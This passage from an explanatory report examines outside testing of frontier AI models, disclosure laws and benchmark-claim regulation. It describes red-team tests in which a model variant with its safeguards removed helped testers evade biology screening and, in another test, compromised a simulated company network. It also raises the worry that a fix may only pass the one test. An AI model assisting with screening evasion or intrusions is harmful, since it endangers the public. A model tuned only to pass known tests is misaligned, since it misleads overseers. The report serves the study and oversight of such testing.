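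| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | CAISI, under agreements with companies | CAISI or the company, with no general duty to publish | The US government |
| METR | METR | METR, which for GPT-5.6 Sol needed OpenAI's approval | Donors, with free model access from companies |
| ARC Prize | ARC Prize | ARC Prize | Donors, sometimes with credits from the developer |

All four depend on companies for early access. A government institute doesn't need a company's money, but a company that dislikes its findings could refuse to cooperate next time. ARC Prize is less vulnerable to this because it can test most models once they are on sale. It labels a score "verified" if it ran the model itself on puzzles that the public can't see, but readers still need to check which of the two harnesses produced the score.

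CAISI is part of the Commerce Department and focuses on national security. Its work with companies can affect a release even if the public sees few results. Before launching GPT-5.6, OpenAI showed the US government what the model could do, and at the government's request it released the model to a limited group first. CAISI doesn't need permission to test a model that anyone can download, and in 2025 it published a critical evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models.

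Private specialists also get early access. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an assessment of biological risks that began on 26 October, 22 days before the release. SecureBio tested an early variant in which OpenAI had switched off the separate programs that screen for dangerous biology. The testers asked for help evading screening, and the model itself rarely refused. SecureBio reported its first findings after four days. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the test.

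This is the clearest case in the 2026 releases of outside testing changing a model before the public got it. The danger to customers was smaller than it may sound, because every variant with the full safeguards had refused from the start. The perfect result after the fix comes from the same test that exposed the problem. OpenAI may have corrected that behaviour without making the model more careful about other biological requests. A test that OpenAI hadn't seen would help settle this.

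### The British test of Astra's hacking

AISI published a much more dramatic result on 1 December. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. Most such test networks contain deliberate weaknesses for the attacker to find, but Zero Energy has none, so a model has to find a route that nobody planned. The network's designers worked out how an attacker might get in, and security specialists reviewed the design.

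GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the Zero Energy network in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical failure stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A model with a true success rate of 78% would have only about a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row, so GPT-6.2 Astra's rate on this network is probably higher. Because all 12 runs used the same network, they are good evidence that the model can attack Zero Energy reliably, but much weaker evidence about how many real companies it could break into.

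AISI also disclosed that a mistake in the set-up had given the models more access at the start than intended, so nobody can tell from these runs how often Astra would have succeeded without it. If Sol had the same advantage, the mistake matters less for the comparison between the two, because Sol still failed. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and no human defenders were trying to stop the attack. A customer who asked the public version to do the same would face refusals, and a real company might notice the intruder.

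Despite these limits, AISI concluded that the result supported OpenAI's Critical rating. This is stronger evidence than OpenAI's own assessment alone, because AISI built the network and had no model to sell. AISI's disclosure of the mistake also makes the report more trustworthy, since leaving it out would have made the result look cleaner.

### What the disclosure laws require

California was the first American state to require reports on frontier models. Its law SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers must publish a transparency report by the day they deploy a new model. Every report must include details such as the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results and say how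 far outside evaluators were involved. Developers can meet these requirements by including the information in a system card.

The law would probably have made the late reports of 2025 illegal if it had applied then and the models were large enough. A company could still argue that it had not "deployed" a model, because the term excludes access given mainly to develop or evaluate one. Google called its first release of Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental, but that would be a weak defence because the general public was using the model for everyday tasks.

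SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The definition covers only incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, through one of a few listed causes, such as weapons of mass destruction or autonomous cyberattacks. A false score on a hacking test could therefore break the law, but one on a puzzle or programming test almost certainly wouldn't. Companies may redact their reports to protect trade secrets or public safety, but they must describe and justify any redactions as far as those concerns allow.

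New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The legislature's first version, from June 2025, would have required large developers to keep records of their safety tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on changes that brought it much closer to California's. Large developers will have to publish their safety rules and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The act also focuses on severe harm, so it won't require companies to explain their scores on mathematics tests.

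The European Union asks for more detail, but most of it goes to regulators, and the public gets at most a summary. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and test them against attacks. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Those that sign its safety chapter promise to give the EU's AI Office a report on each such model before release. The report must justify the decision to release the model and include at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Signatories also promise to test thoroughly enough that they don't underestimate a model's abilities, which addresses Stein-Perlman's complaint.

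The AI Act comes closest to covering ordinary capability scores. Providers of general-purpose models must document their testing and its results, and the AI Office can ask for that documentation. Officials could therefore find out how a company obtained a score, but customers have no right to that information.

### Advertising and securities law

Older laws against misleading the public cover launch claims more directly. In the United States, advertisers need a reasonable basis for any factual claim about a product before they make it. In 2025, the Federal Trade Commission applied this rule to Workado, an AI company that had advertised a program for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The commission said the program was only 53% accurate on general writing in independent testing, and its order barred Workado from making such claims without reliable evidence.

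A benchmark score for a reasoning model is a factual claim. A claim to have "the world's most intelligent" model is harder to challenge, because courts usually treat vague praise as something that reasonable buyers don't rely on. The hardest cases lie between the two. A score of 99.9% that the company did obtain isn't false, but a table that compares it with a rival's score from a different test harness might still mislead readers. American law lets competitors sue over misleading comparisons, and EU rules require comparative advertising to be objective and verifiable. No court or regulator appears to have decided how these rules apply to a launch table, so companies have little guidance on what its footnotes need to contain.

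Securities law protects investors, not customers. A company that sells shares, whether public or private, may not mislead investors by misstating an important fact or by leaving out what they need to understand a statement it makes. In 2024, the Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment advisers a total of $400,000 for false claims about their use of AI. Anthropic's claim that Claude writes more than 90% of the company's code carries more legal risk in a share-sale filing than it would in a launch post. But investors would have to show that an error would matter to a reasonable buyer of shares, and a two-point mistake on one benchmark probably wouldn't.

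### Audited scores and standard forms

Under one proposal, independent auditors would run launch tests instead of the companies. A developer would send its model to an auditor at least a week before release and name the tests it wanted. The auditor would run them by a standard method and publish the results on launch day, good or bad. If the developer wanted its own harness used, the auditor would report that score beside the standard one. Supporters point to Euro NCAP, which has published independent crash-test ratings for cars since 1997. Carmakers first complained that no car could get the top rating, but a Volvo earned it five months later.

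The comparison with cars is limited because a car's design stays the same after a crash test, while an AI model can change between testing and launch. OpenAI says it substantially changed GPT-6.2 Astra in the last three or four days before its launch, so an auditor who had received the model a week earlier would have tested a version that customers never got. Even with three weeks, SecureBio had to work with changing variants. An auditor could deal with this by publishing an identifier for the version it tested and repeating a few tests on the released product.

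Paying for audits is another problem, because thorough agentic tests can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. If the developer pays, the auditor has a reason to please it. Having several funders and banning company seats on the auditor's board would reduce that pressure. It would also make sense to audit only the few scores a company uses in its main claims. Auditing all 40 rows in the Astra tables would cost much more and add little that most readers need.

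Standard forms would be an inexpensive way to make missing details much easier to notice than they are in a long report. In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) reviewed 68 papers on reporting problems and designed a short form that lists each ability, benchmark, metric, score and prompting method. They filled it in for three models. For a small Qwen model from Alibaba, they had no metric to enter for six of the 11 capability scores and no safety results.

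The form was not designed mainly for reasoning models. It has no separate boxes for reasoning effort, harness, number of attempts, number of items or margin of error, although developers could put some of these in the footnotes. Adding those five boxes would take developers almost no extra work, because they already need most of this information to run the test.

Dhar and colleagues also want every report to come with a way to challenge its claims and a named team that must reply by set deadlines. A change log with the old score, the new score and the reason for the change would have answered most of the questions about the revised Astra scores. OpenAI already keeps a partial log like this for its system cards and could do the same for its launch posts without waiting for a law or an auditor.
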